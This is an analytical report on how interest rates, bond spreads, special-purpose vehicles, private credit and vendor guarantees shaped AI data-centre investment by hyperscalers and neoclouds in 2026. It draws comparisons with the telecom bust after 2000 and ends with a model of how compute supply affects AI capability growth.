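In Apollo's *AI Boom*, Slok argues that rising share prices at the largest technology companies ultimately paid for the data centres, and that broad financial conditions matter more than the policy rate. If he is right, the companies kept building because equity stayed cheap even as borrowing became expensive.

Companies can invest more easily when their share prices are high. An AI laboratory that wants to raise $10 billion has to sell 5 per cent of itself if investors value it at $200 billion, but 10 per cent if they value it at $100 billion. A listed company with a high share price can pay its engineers partly in shares and keep the cash for chips. It can also borrow more easily, because lenders know it could sell shares to repay them. Perhaps most important, shareholders rarely object to a huge capital budget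 while the share price is rising.

Higher interest rates tend to lower share prices because they reduce the present value of future profits, especially distant ones. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a dollar of profit due in ten years is worth 46 cents today. At 9 per cent it is worth 42 cents, about 9 per cent less. The same increase lowers the present value of a dollar due in three years by less than 3 per cent. AI companies expect much of their profit to arrive late, so their shares should be unusually sensitive to higher rates unless investors raise their profit forecasts at the same time, as they did from 2023 to 2025.

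The Nasdaq share index fell by a third in 2022 as interest rates rose, and Meta lost nearly two-thirds of its value. In October one of its shareholders, Altimeter Capital, published a letter urging the company to cut capex by at least $5 billion a year. Meta was then planning to spend $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023. It lowered the plan twice and spent $28 billion, less than in 2022. Meta was also switching to a cheaper data-centre design, as it said at the time, and its advertising business had weakened, so the episode doesn't prove that higher interest rates cut its investment. It is still the closest any hyperscaler has come to cutting investment under pressure from shareholders, and it happened while rates were rising fastest.

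Conditions in late 2026 resemble 2022 in some ways. Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, said in October that the higher policy rate had slightly tightened credit, which could slow business investment, and had arguably contributed to recent falls in share prices, according to Geo News' *Fed keeps rates unchanged as strong growth and stubborn inflation complicate outlook* (2026). The economist Menzie Chinn adds in the Econbrowser article that AI investment now exceeds the cash that the companies' businesses generate. In the theory he uses, a company spends its own cash first, because that is its cheapest funding and its cost depends little on market rates. Once the cash is gone, each further project has to earn enough to cover the yield on new bonds. A company could thus ignore interest rates for years and then become sensitive to them simply because it has run out of cash. Morgan Stanley expects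 hyperscalers to spend about $3 trillion on data centres and other infrastructure through 2028 and to cover only about half of it from cash flow, according to Ma.

The Treasury yield can fall just as finance for AI gets harder to raise. When investors sold technology and AI shares in the autumn of 2026, many of them bought government bonds instead, and the ten-year yield dropped from its peak to about 4.8 per cent. The lower yield helped the Treasury and home buyers, but AI companies hoping to sell shares at the time were worse off.

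### What finance chiefs say and what companies do

Research on other industries also finds that companies respond weakly to interest rates. *Why Isn't Business Investment More Sensitive to Interest Rates?* (Steven Sharpe and Gustavo Suarez, 2021) analysed a 2012 survey in which more than 500 chief financial officers said how far their borrowing costs would have to move before they changed their investment plans. Only 8 per cent would invest more if rates fell by one point, and 68 per cent said that no fall would make them invest more. They were somewhat more sensitive to increases. If rates rose by one point, 16 per cent would invest less, and another 15 per cent would do so if rates rose by up to two points.

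The most common explanations were that the company had plenty of cash or that rates were already low. Companies that expected fast revenue growth were less sensitive than others, which fits the hyperscalers of 2023. But the ten-year yield averaged only 1.8 per cent in 2012, and answers about a hypothetical rise from that level may not hold at a yield of 5 per cent. The survey also counted companies rather than dollars, so total investment could fall a lot if the 31 per cent who would cut back included the biggest investors.

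For *Corporate Discount Rates* (2025), Niels Gormsen, Kilian Huber and their assistants read transcripts of companies' conference calls with investors since 2002. They recorded each mention of the return a company requires from a new project and of its own estimate of its cost of capital. When the cost of capital rises by one percentage point, the required return rises by only about 0.3 points on average. Managers evidently keep the same target, such as 15 per cent, for years.

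In the earlier chip example, a company whose cost of capital rises by three points would therefore evaluate its chips as if the rate had risen by 0.9 points. Its calculated user cost would rise by 2.6 per cent instead of 8.6 per cent. Slow-moving targets delay and weaken the effect of higher rates, but they don't protect a company that cannot raise the money at all. They also delay and weaken the effect of lower rates, so a fall in interest rates in 2027 wouldn't necessarily set off a new wave of orders.

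Neither study separates the effect of higher rates from that of the strong demand that often accompanies them. Other economists isolate unexpected rate changes by measuring how far interest-rate futures move in the minutes around a Federal Reserve announcement, when little else is likely to change. They then track companies' investment over the following quarters. These studies find that unexpected rate rises reduce investment, but they differ on which companies respond most. In *Financial Heterogeneity and the Investment Channel of Monetary Policy* (2020), Pablo Ottonello and Thomas Winberry find the strongest response among companies with little risk of default. In *Monetary Policy, Corporate Finance, and Investment* (2023), James Cloyne and colleagues find it among young companies that pay no dividends. The first result suggests that hyperscalers are more sensitive to rates than Powell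 supposed, while the second suggests that neoclouds respond most. Both studies use data from before the AI boom, so it's hard to know which applies better to data-centre investment.

### The Taiwan dollar

Interest rates also move exchange rates, and chips cross several borders before they reach a data centre. TSMC earns nearly all its revenue in US dollars but pays many of its costs in Taiwan dollars. It told investors in 2025 that each 1 per cent rise in the Taiwan dollar lowers its gross margin by about 0.4 percentage points. That summer it expected the currency to rise 6.6 per cent in a single quarter, lowering its gross margin by about 2.6 points, but it did not change its plan to invest $38 billion to $42 billion that year.

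A stronger Taiwan dollar has very little effect on the price of an accelerator. The processor dies and packaging of a B200 cost Nvidia about $2,000. If the Taiwan dollar rose by 10 per cent and TSMC raised its prices by the same percentage, the chip would cost $200 more to make, or 0.6 per cent of a $35,000 selling price. But higher American interest rates usually strengthen the US dollar, which would improve TSMC's margin. A strong US dollar would affect buyers in Europe or Japan much more than American buyers, because it raises the whole price of an Nvidia chip in local currency.

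### When finance for telecom networks stopped

The telecom bust after 2000 is the clearest case of investors abandoning a boom in network equipment. American telephone and internet companies had borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay optical fibre, encouraged by claims that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Their capital spending fell from roughly $118 billion in 2000 to about $57 billion in 2003, according to the industry association USTelecom, and had not returned to its old level twenty years later.

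The Federal Reserve had raised its policy rate to 6.5 per cent by May 2000, which may have helped to end the boom. It cut the rate to 1.75 per cent by the end of 2001 and to 1 per cent in June 2003. The average ten-year government bond yield fell from 6.03 per cent in 2000 to 4.01 per cent in 2003, yet investment halved because lenders no longer trusted the borrowers. The extra yield on risky corporate bonds reached around ten percentage points in 2002, and the network companies Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt that year.

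Equipment makers suffered along with their customers. Lucent, then one of the largest, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. When those customers failed, Lucent lost the sales and some of the money it had lent. Its revenue fell by about 70 per cent in three years.

It is impossible to say how much of this was due to a shortage of finance, because the telecom companies had also built far more fibre than anyone needed, and lenders were right to stop lending. In 2026, by contrast, customers are waiting for AI computing power, and hyperscalers earn large profits from other businesses. The neoclouds look more like the telecom companies because they borrow against revenue they have not yet earned.

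A similar halt could do more lasting damage to AI's computing capacity than the earlier one did to the internet's capacity. Fibre stays usable in the ground for decades, and later owners bought much of it cheaply and used it. If companies stopped buying chips for three years, a chip with a five-year working life would use up more than half of it before purchases resumed.

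## How tighter credit in 2026 affected different buyers of AI hardware

Lenders kept financing AI companies in 2026, whereas they had abandoned telecom companies after 2000, but they charged more, and the increase varied widely between borrowers. In early November, long-dated Microsoft bonds yielded about 6 per cent, while some CoreWeave bonds yielded over 16 per cent. How much such yields limit a company's chip purchases depends on the kind of debt it uses, when it has to repay, and whether a richer party has promised to cover losses.

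### Why companies with cash began to borrow

The largest technology companies used to buy equipment out of operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before capital spending. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), attributes the shift towards borrowing mainly to the size of the investment. Capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle grew faster than revenue, until some of them had little cash left over. Debt also suits long-lived assets, because a company can repay it over the years in which a data centre earns money. The economists considered selling shares less attractive, since AI share prices are volatile and new shares dilute existing owners' stakes. Alphabet had nevertheless announced an $80 billion share sale by June 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026).

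Hyperscalers issued over $120 billion of debt in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion over the previous five years, according to a Bank of America estimate in CNA's *Jitters over AI spending set to grow*. The five largest sold $222 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to a BIS count reported by Infobae (2026). The whole technology sector borrowed about $500 billion over the same months, according to The Straits Times. UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* cites a Goldman Sachs calculation that hyperscalers' combined capex exceeded their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

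Some of the money comes from private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that such loans to AI companies grew from almost nothing a decade ago to over $200 billion. The average spread was 6.2 percentage points, almost the same as the 6.1 points other borrowers paid. They found this odd because lenders were treating AI companies as ordinary risks while shareholders were pricing in exceptional profits, so either the lenders were charging too little or the shareholders were paying too much.

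By autumn 2026, bond investors had begun to demand a higher premium on AI debt. Spreads on AI-linked bonds were around 115 basis points, compared with 78 for corporate bonds in general, according to Infobae. A year earlier, a rise in spreads on a basket of hyperscaler bonds from 50 to 78 basis points had caused alarm, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market* (2025).

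### A hyperscaler's bond

A company that sells an ordinary bond promises to pay a fixed rate of interest, called the coupon, and to repay the whole sum on a set date. The buyers have no claim on any particular data centre, so they judge whether the company as a whole can repay them.

On 2 November 2026, Oracle (2026) priced $10 billion of such bonds in five parts. The coupons run from 7 per cent on notes due in 2029 to 8.65 per cent on notes due in 2046, and the interest costs Oracle $777 million a year in total. *Oracle Anleihe* (2026), a German market report, gives the spreads as 2.4 percentage points on the shortest notes and 3.35 on the longest. In February, Oracle had paid spreads of 0.95 and 1.7 percentage points for the same maturities.

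The wider spreads added about 1.6 percentage points to Oracle's borrowing cost, or roughly $160 million a year on $10 billion. If Oracle spent the money on chips and repaid it over five years, the increase would raise each yearly payment by only about 4 per cent. Government bonds of the same maturity as the longest notes yielded about 5.3 per cent, which accounts for most of the 8.65 per cent on those notes.

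Investors had particular reason to be wary of Oracle. It had $125 billion of debt at the end of August, almost twice its yearly revenue, and much of its future income depends on OpenAI, which is losing money. In July S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above the "junk" grades that many pension funds and insurers are restricted from holding. According to *Oracle Anleihen* (2026), the company had said in June that it would take on no more debt that calendar year.

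Oracle still found plenty of lenders. Orders for its $10 billion of bonds peaked at $38 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*. Selling shares was arguably harder. Reuters' *Oracle raises $20 billion through stock and bond sales* reports that Oracle sold $10 billion of shares at the same time, at 11.2 per cent below the previous Friday's closing price. It therefore had to issue about 13 per cent more shares than it would have at Friday's price.

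### A special-purpose vehicle

Meta has borrowed in its own name, but it also uses special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that own a data centre and carry the debt. Hindustan Times, reprinting a Wall Street Journal article, describes the one for its project in El Paso, Texas, which works as follows:

1. Funds managed by the investment firm BlackRock take 80 per cent of the project.
2. A holding company for that stake, called Sopaipilla Investor, sells $12.55 billion of notes that mature in 2048.
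3. Meta leases the data centre, and its rent provides the money to pay the noteholders.
4. If Meta leaves early or doesn't renew the lease, it has to make the noteholders whole. This promise is called a residual-value guarantee.

If the vehicle still owed $10 billion when Meta left, and the site were worth only $6 billion, Meta would have to pay the remaining $4 billion. Meta has therefore kept much of the risk that the data centre loses value, although most of the debt never appears on its balance sheet. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". An investor who counts only the debts in a hyperscaler's accounts will underestimate how much the company has promised to pay.

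Because of the guarantee, S&P rated the El Paso notes A+ and Fitch rated them AA−. Even so, Sopaipilla had to offer about 7.5 per cent in the summer of 2026, or 2.875 points more than the ten-year Treasury yield. Interest at that rate comes to about $940 million a year. Bonds for a similar Meta project in Louisiana were yielding half a point less, a difference worth $63 million a year on the El Paso debt. Ordinary hyperscaler bonds yielded even less, at 5.2 to 6.7 per cent for recent issues of up to 19 years, according to The Business Times' *The perverse effects of the AI investment boom* (2026).

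Meta is paying considerably more to keep the borrowing separate, though part of the extra cost comes from the longer maturity. Its executives have told bankers that the company will need hundreds of billions of dollars more. S&P still rates Meta's own debt AA−, but in late October it warned that it might lower the rating.

### A neocloud's loan secured on chips

CoreWeave has no large older business to borrow against. It usually borrows through delayed-draw term loans secured by its chips and customer contracts. Lenders commit a maximum sum, and CoreWeave draws on it as it buys equipment for customers who have already signed contracts. Several of these loans go to special-purpose vehicles that hold specific equipment and contracts. The customer's payments should repay the lenders while the chips are still useful, which makes the chips' resale value less important.

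These loans have grown quickly. KSL's *Private credit roundup* lists one of $2.3 billion in 2023, one of $7.5 billion in 2024 and one of $8.5 billion in March 2026. Such loans usually carry floating rates. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave agreed a $2.6 billion loan at 4 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark based on overnight loans, and sold unsecured notes at 9 per cent (CoreWeave, 2025).

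The spread that lenders want on new debt is a bigger problem for CoreWeave than the Federal Reserve's rate increases. The company has told regulators that a one-point rise in interest rates would add only about $30 million to its interest costs, according to Infobae. If that is a yearly figure, only about $3 billion of its debt was exposed to rate changes when it made the estimate, and the rest must have had fixed rates or contracts that fixed them. On that basis, the Federal Reserve's quarter-point increase in September would cost CoreWeave less than $8 million a year.

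### Yields and interest bills compared

The table compares the four borrowers. The spreads for Microsoft and CoreWeave and the yearly interest bills are calculations from reported figures.

| Borrower and debt | Date in 2026 | Yield | Spread over Treasuries | Interest bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, long-dated bonds | 2 November | about 6.1% | about 0.8 points | – |
| Meta's El Paso vehicle, notes due 2048 | summer | about 7.5% | 2.9 points | $940 million a year on $12.55 billion |
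| Oracle, notes due 2029 | 2 November | 7.1% | 2.4 points | $777 million a year on all five parts |
| Oracle, notes due 2046 | 2 November | 8.7% | 3.35 points | included above |
| CoreWeave, notes due 2032 | 6 November | over 16% | over 11 points | $846 million a quarter on all its debt |

Different maturities distort the comparison somewhat. UA.News' *CoreWeave shares fall 16%, bond yields near 15%* gives yields for Oracle and CoreWeave bonds that are both due in 2032. On a single day in October, Oracle's yielded 7.24 per cent and CoreWeave's yielded 14.8 per cent.

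CoreWeave pays a coupon of 9.625 per cent on those notes, and the 16 per cent yield goes to investors who later bought them at a steep discount. CoreWeave's interest in the third quarter was roughly 8 per cent a year of its average debt, calculated using the debt totals in Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026), a hostile but detailed blog article. The market yield would matter if the company had to sell similar notes again. Repaying a loan for chips over five years at 16 per cent instead of 9.6 per cent would add about 17 per cent to each yearly payment.

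Interest has been a fairly steady share of CoreWeave's revenue. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from Fortune (2026), and the rest come from the company's own releases, including CoreWeave (2026). The revenue range for the last quarter is the company's full-year forecast minus the nine-month total in dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Net interest | Interest as a share of revenue |
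|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | $584 million | $104 million | 18% |
| July to September 2025 | $1,365 million | $311 million | 23% |
| April to June 2026 | $2,580 million | $640 million | 25% |
| July to September 2026 | $3,661 million | $846 million | 23% |
| October to December 2026 (forecast) | $4,690–4,990 million | $1,050–1,150 million | 21–25% |

CoreWeave's interest takes up nearly a quarter of its revenue and was four times its operating income in the third quarter, which leaves the company little room for mistakes. Revenue has grown about as fast as interest over the past year, though, so that share has hardly changed. The greater danger is that CoreWeave runs short of new financing. It had $10.6 billion of debt due within twelve months and $4.1 billion of unrestricted cash, according to Freedom Bunker.

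CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). The company expects customers and suppliers to pay for most of its 2027 investment instead. It also raised its prices by 25 per cent in July and by another 10 per cent later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). If its average interest rate rose from 8 to 10 per cent, about 6 per cent more revenue would cover the extra interest. The price rises were far larger, though they probably don't apply to most of the contracts it has already signed.

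### Smaller borrowers

For companies smaller than CoreWeave, lenders have become more selective and credit more expensive. *KI-Anleihen* (2026) reports that a $5 billion loan for a data-centre project called Volta cost over 11 per cent, and that at least 18 riskier data-centre financings carried double-digit yields. CleanSpark, a former bitcoin miner, sold $2.28 billion of five-year bonds at a lower initial yield of 8.25 per cent and received orders for about $10 billion.

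Riley Thompson of the finance company Mitsubishi HC Capital America told CNBC that lenders were really interested in perhaps 20 neoclouds instead of 50. Infobae reports that some banks that had recently competed to finance AI projects were hesitating over new ones, even with guarantees from large technology companies. This looks more like banks rationing credit than charging more for it, since a guarantee from a rich company should make a loan safe enough at some interest rate. The banks' hesitation may also reflect limits on how much they can lend to one industry.

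A fall in lending by private-credit funds is weaker evidence of tighter credit. KSL reports that the funds' direct loans to companies of all kinds fell by 28 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to about $50 billion. But the funds had money to lend, having raised a record amount from investors in the first nine months of the year, and many borrowers were moving to cheaper loans that banks arrange and sell to investors.

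### Projects that slowed, and plans for 2027

Several AI companies reported delays or lower spending in late 2026. Lack of finance was seldom the obvious cause.

| Case | Change | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's New Mexico data centre | Delayed; Oracle invoked force majeure in October | Probably construction or site problems |
| Other hyperscaler projects | Hints of delays and slower growth in spending | Unclear |
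| Sites in Ohio, Texas and Georgia | Possible delays or cancellations | Local political opposition |
| CoreWeave's fourth-quarter capex | Forecast implies about half the third-quarter amount | Probably early deliveries |
| Oracle's later capex | To peak in this fiscal year and the next | Partly pressure from investors |

A shortage of money doesn't normally qualify as force majeure. The hints about other projects come from hyperscalers' earnings reports, which CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026) summarises. Goldman Sachs estimates that local moratoriums could affect 45 per cent of planned American data-centre capacity, which would be a much larger obstacle than interest rates a few percentage points higher.

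CoreWeave raised the bottom of its full-year investment forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion because it expected to install equipment sooner. The new range leaves $6 billion to $8 billion for the fourth quarter, down from $14.5 billion in the third, but this drop is not a cut to the full-year plan, because CoreWeave had spent more than planned in the third quarter.

Financing affected Oracle's plans more clearly. In late October the company promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional AI financing through fiscal 2030. Its shares rose about 11 per cent on the day its finance chief also promised an earlier return to positive cash flow. Oracle then raised the $20 billion within about a week. S&P had expected a cash shortfall of almost $42 billion in fiscal 2027 alone. On that forecast, Oracle can keep its promise only if it earns more than S&P expected, spends less, or gets customers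 and landlords to buy more of the equipment.

This evidence misses many smaller cases. A listed company has to disclose a major change of plan, but a private developer that fails to get a loan usually has no reason to announce it. Cancelled projects at such developers could add up to a significant number of chips.

JPMorgan still expects hyperscalers' infrastructure spending to grow, from about $800 billion in 2026 to over $1 trillion in 2027. Moody's forecast for the five largest and CoreWeave is also close to $1 trillion. Growth of around 25 per cent would be much slower than in the previous two years, but it doesn't suggest that tighter credit has stopped the expansion. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $440 billion of debt in 2027, up from $296 billion so far in 2026. Bank of America expects total AI-related borrowing to peak in 2027 at $685 billion and fall by 23 per cent in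 2028.

Forecasts for CoreWeave depend much more on lenders. Michael Turrin of Wells Fargo, who recommends the shares, thinks the company could invest up to $66 billion in 2027 and would need at least $25 billion in additional debt. Bernstein estimates that CoreWeave needs $76 billion in new financing to deliver its existing orders. Goldman Sachs puts the funding gap at $22.9 billion if customers pay 20 per cent of their contracts in advance, and $36.7 billion if they don't.

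### Guarantees and customers' money

CoreWeave can keep buying chips partly because its lenders are relying largely on payments from customers with better credit. It had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September 2026. About two-thirds of its order backlog is with companies with investment-grade ratings, such as Microsoft and Meta, according to a Deutsche Bank estimate in UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*.

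Advance payments help even more. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. At early November yields, raising $1 billion would cost Microsoft about $60 million a year, and CoreWeave about $160 million if it sold unsecured bonds. When Microsoft pays in advance, CoreWeave in effect uses Microsoft's credit rating. An AI laboratory that has to borrow or sell shares to make the payment helps much less.

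Nvidia supports buyers of its chips in a similar way. According to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*, it has promised to buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't rent out through April 2032. In the summer of 2026 Nvidia was also discussing a guarantee of roughly $250 billion for an OpenAI data-centre project in Ohio. In August it announced a plan with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to arrange $500 billion of financing for AI infrastructure, most of it presumably other investors' money.

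Guarantees like these can turn one company's failure into losses for several. Suppose an AI laboratory earns less revenue than expected and stops paying for capacity it rented from CoreWeave. CoreWeave loses the rent but still owes its lenders. Nvidia then has to pay for the unused capacity, while weaker demand for AI is probably also reducing its chip sales. Lucent had the same problem with its telecom customers, although Nvidia has far higher profits to absorb a loss.

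One bad contract at CoreWeave could also leave less for lenders who had nothing to do with it. The company has $41.6 billion of recourse debt and only $5.2 billion of non-recourse debt, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). If the assets behind a recourse loan don't cover it, the lender can claim on the company's other assets.

Investors seem to have noticed the risk. In the month to early November, the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default rose by 76 per cent, to about 139 basis points a year. That is still less than half the cost for Oracle's debt, and an eighth of the cost for CoreWeave's. AI laboratories may also be finding it harder to raise money. Anthropic, another CoreWeave customer, began marketing its shares on 10 November at a target valuation below earlier estimates.

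### Whether AI borrowing raises interest rates

AI companies borrow so much that they may be pushing up the interest rates they pay. *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, describes three ways this could happen. All three involve duration, a measure of how much a bond's price falls when yields rise. Long-term fixed-rate bonds have the most duration, and investors want extra yield for holding more of it.

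Hyperscalers' long bonds have the most direct effect. The Dallas economists expected about $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026, carrying as much duration as $360 billion of ten-year Treasuries. That is about an eighth of the duration the US Treasury sells in a year. Alphabet sold a 100-year sterling bond and received £9.5 billion of orders for £1 billion of debt, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026).

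Interest-rate swaps can have the same effect without a bond sale. A private lender usually wants a floating rate, while the owner of a data centre prefers a fixed one. The owner takes the floating-rate loan and signs a swap with a bank, paying a fixed rate and receiving a floating one. Someone else then carries the risk of the fixed rate. Market participants suggested that such swaps added as much duration in the last quarter of 2025 as $50 billion or more of ten-year bonds.

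AI borrowers may also displace banks and other financial companies, which issued 38 per cent of investment-grade bonds in 2025. Financial companies generally swap their fixed-rate bonds into floating-rate debt, so they take on duration that other investors would otherwise have to hold. If hyperscalers' bonds replace theirs, the market loses that demand for duration even though total borrowing stays the same.

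De Vere and colleagues found changes in long-term Treasury and swap rates that fit this explanation, but one of their three measures moved in the opposite direction from what part of the explanation implies. They did not estimate how many basis points AI debt had added to Treasury yields.

Infobae reported in November that the BIS had found, in a later bulletin, that news about AI financing had only a small and brief effect on Treasuries in 2026, though this could change if companies kept borrowing at the same pace. The finding is reassuring about individual bond sales but less informative about a gradual increase in supply that investors had expected for months, since prices would have adjusted before the news.

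MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) gives another reason to expect a modest effect. AI bonds compete most directly with Treasuries when investors consider them almost as safe, so they become a poorer substitute as their spreads widen. Adam Donaldson of Commonwealth Bank considers this competition more important. He argues in HeadTopics' *AI borrowing boom adds to higher interest costs for governments and households* that AI companies have helped to raise government yields, and points out that Alphabet's first Australian-dollar bonds had 10- and 20-year maturities, which governments often use.

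The effects in Europe have been milder so far. Hyperscalers had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding, just over 1 per cent of the main corporate indexes, and European Central Bank researchers found little disruption to other companies' borrowing costs. Dolan (2026), in *US hyperscalers’ euro thirst*, reports the researchers' concern that if the borrowing continues, investors might sell other companies' bonds to make room for hyperscalers' debt.

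Even under pessimistic assumptions, the effect on chip purchases would be small. If AI debt raised all long-term yields by half a percentage point, from 5 to 5.5 per cent, the yearly payment on chips financed over five years would rise by 1.4 per cent, and the payment on a building financed over twenty years would rise by 4.3 per cent. House builders and governments would bear more of the cost because they borrow for longer.

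### If financing stopped suddenly

In its annual report of June 2026, the BIS warned that disappointing returns on AI "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing" and a long slump in investment. Lichtenberg (2026) summarises the reasoning in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*. Each hyperscaler believes that only a few companies will dominate AI, so it invests heavily to be one of them. In the BIS's model of this contest, the industry's total payoff net of investment shrinks as spending rises and can become negative. All the companies are then vulnerable to the same bad news.

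Zhang Tao, who represents the BIS in Asia, thinks a correction could happen much faster than past banking crises because so much of the money comes from hedge funds and private credit. That may be too pessimistic about private credit, since Aldasoro and colleagues note that most such funds lock in investors' money for around four to eight years, which protects them from sudden mass withdrawals. But these funds can still refuse to make new loans, and some funds open to small investors have already had to sell assets to meet withdrawals.

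In October and November 2026, CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed prices, and the cost of insuring them passed 1,289 basis points a year in early November. Investors kept lending to stronger companies. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond sales totalling $67 billion in little more than a week from 29 October. Demand for computing power was still strong, so this period was only a partial test. It did not show what would happen if investors lost confidence in AI revenue, which is the BIS's main concern.

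Debt coming due could make such a loss of confidence worse. Moody's expects a wave of loans due between 2027 and 2029 to test weaker borrowers. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counts $13.4 billion of fixed-rate data-centre debt due in 2027. It estimates that refinancing this debt at the Treasury yields of October 2026 would cost at least $380 million a year more, even if spreads stayed the same. The borrowers could probably afford that, but they would be in serious trouble if no one would refinance the debt.

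Hyperscalers' investment appears to depend partly on new credit. In late 2025 JPMorgan expected them to generate about $725 billion of operating cash flow in 2026. On a rough calculation, if they could borrow nothing in 2027 and put that whole amount into capex, they would spend about 9 per cent less than in 2026 and at least 27 per cent less than JPMorgan now expects for 2027. Dividends and debt repayments would deepen the cut, while growing cash flow and the roughly $350 billion they held in cash and investments would soften it.

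CoreWeave would have to cut far more. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent $23.6 billion in cash on equipment but generated $5.6 billion from operations, enough to cover only about a quarter of that spending. Gartner, a research firm, expects financial pressure to force over 80 per cent of neoclouds to give up their independence.

If neoclouds were the only buyers to lose credit, the world might have nearly as many working AI chips as before. CoreWeave's capex is about 5 per cent of what hyperscalers spend, and while accelerators are scarce, a richer company would probably buy the ones CoreWeave couldn't afford. Bankrupt neoclouds' existing chips would also pass to new owners. But if financing stopped because AI revenue had disappointed everyone, hyperscalers would cut their own orders at the same time. Nvidia would then have fewer buyers for its new chips, and its guarantees could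 oblige it to rent back some of the chips it had already sold.

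## Estimates of how hardware supply affects the speed of AI progress

A company that loses a loan or waits two years for memory ends up with less computing power, or "compute", than it planned. How much this slows AI progress depends on how closely AI's abilities follow compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most direct estimate. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI's abilities. Later evidence suggests that the link is weaker, but still strong enough for a lasting slowdown in chip supply to matter far more than a rise in chip prices.

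### Compute and the length of tasks

The model measures ability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI system with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour completes about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the best systems' time horizon doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's compute for training and experiments grew steadily at nearly the same pace over that period.

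Two equations connect time horizon with compute. The first is:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train the system, and A is the efficiency of the training algorithms. If A doubles, a developer gets the same result from half as many calculations. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed of improvement, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. Lambda (λ) measures how much extra experiments help, and beta (β) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. The equation comes from a 1995 theory of economic growth by Charles Jones, but Whitfill and colleagues leave out the researchers and keep only their compute.

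If E grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles within months at λ/β times that rate, where the extra experiments just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The growth of the time horizon is then the growth of C plus the growth of A, multiplied by gamma (γ), the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 per cent more training compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total compute, this simplifies to:

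growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the two growth rates will remain proportional. Because these rates compound, halving fivefold annual growth gives 2.24-fold annual growth, at which compute takes two years to grow fivefold.

A constant γ also implies that, among models of different sizes with the same algorithms, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic scales, and that other algorithms should give a line with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, estimating most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A shared slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. The largest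 models fell a little below the line, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text instead of giving larger models more. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 94.9 per cent. The estimated γ was about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37 per cent.

The fit is good, but it relies on 30 data points from two families, and other theories also predict a straight line. A slightly curved line fits better, at 97.2 per cent. With the curve, a compute slowdown would delay reaching a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two, because each further gain would need more compute than the last.

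Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. On that projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown.

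### Newer compute plans and time horizons

OpenAI's later plans fit the fast part of this projection. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the company's data-centre capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and that OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But these figures don't cover the years after 2027, and the forecast delay comes entirely from a slowdown in those years.

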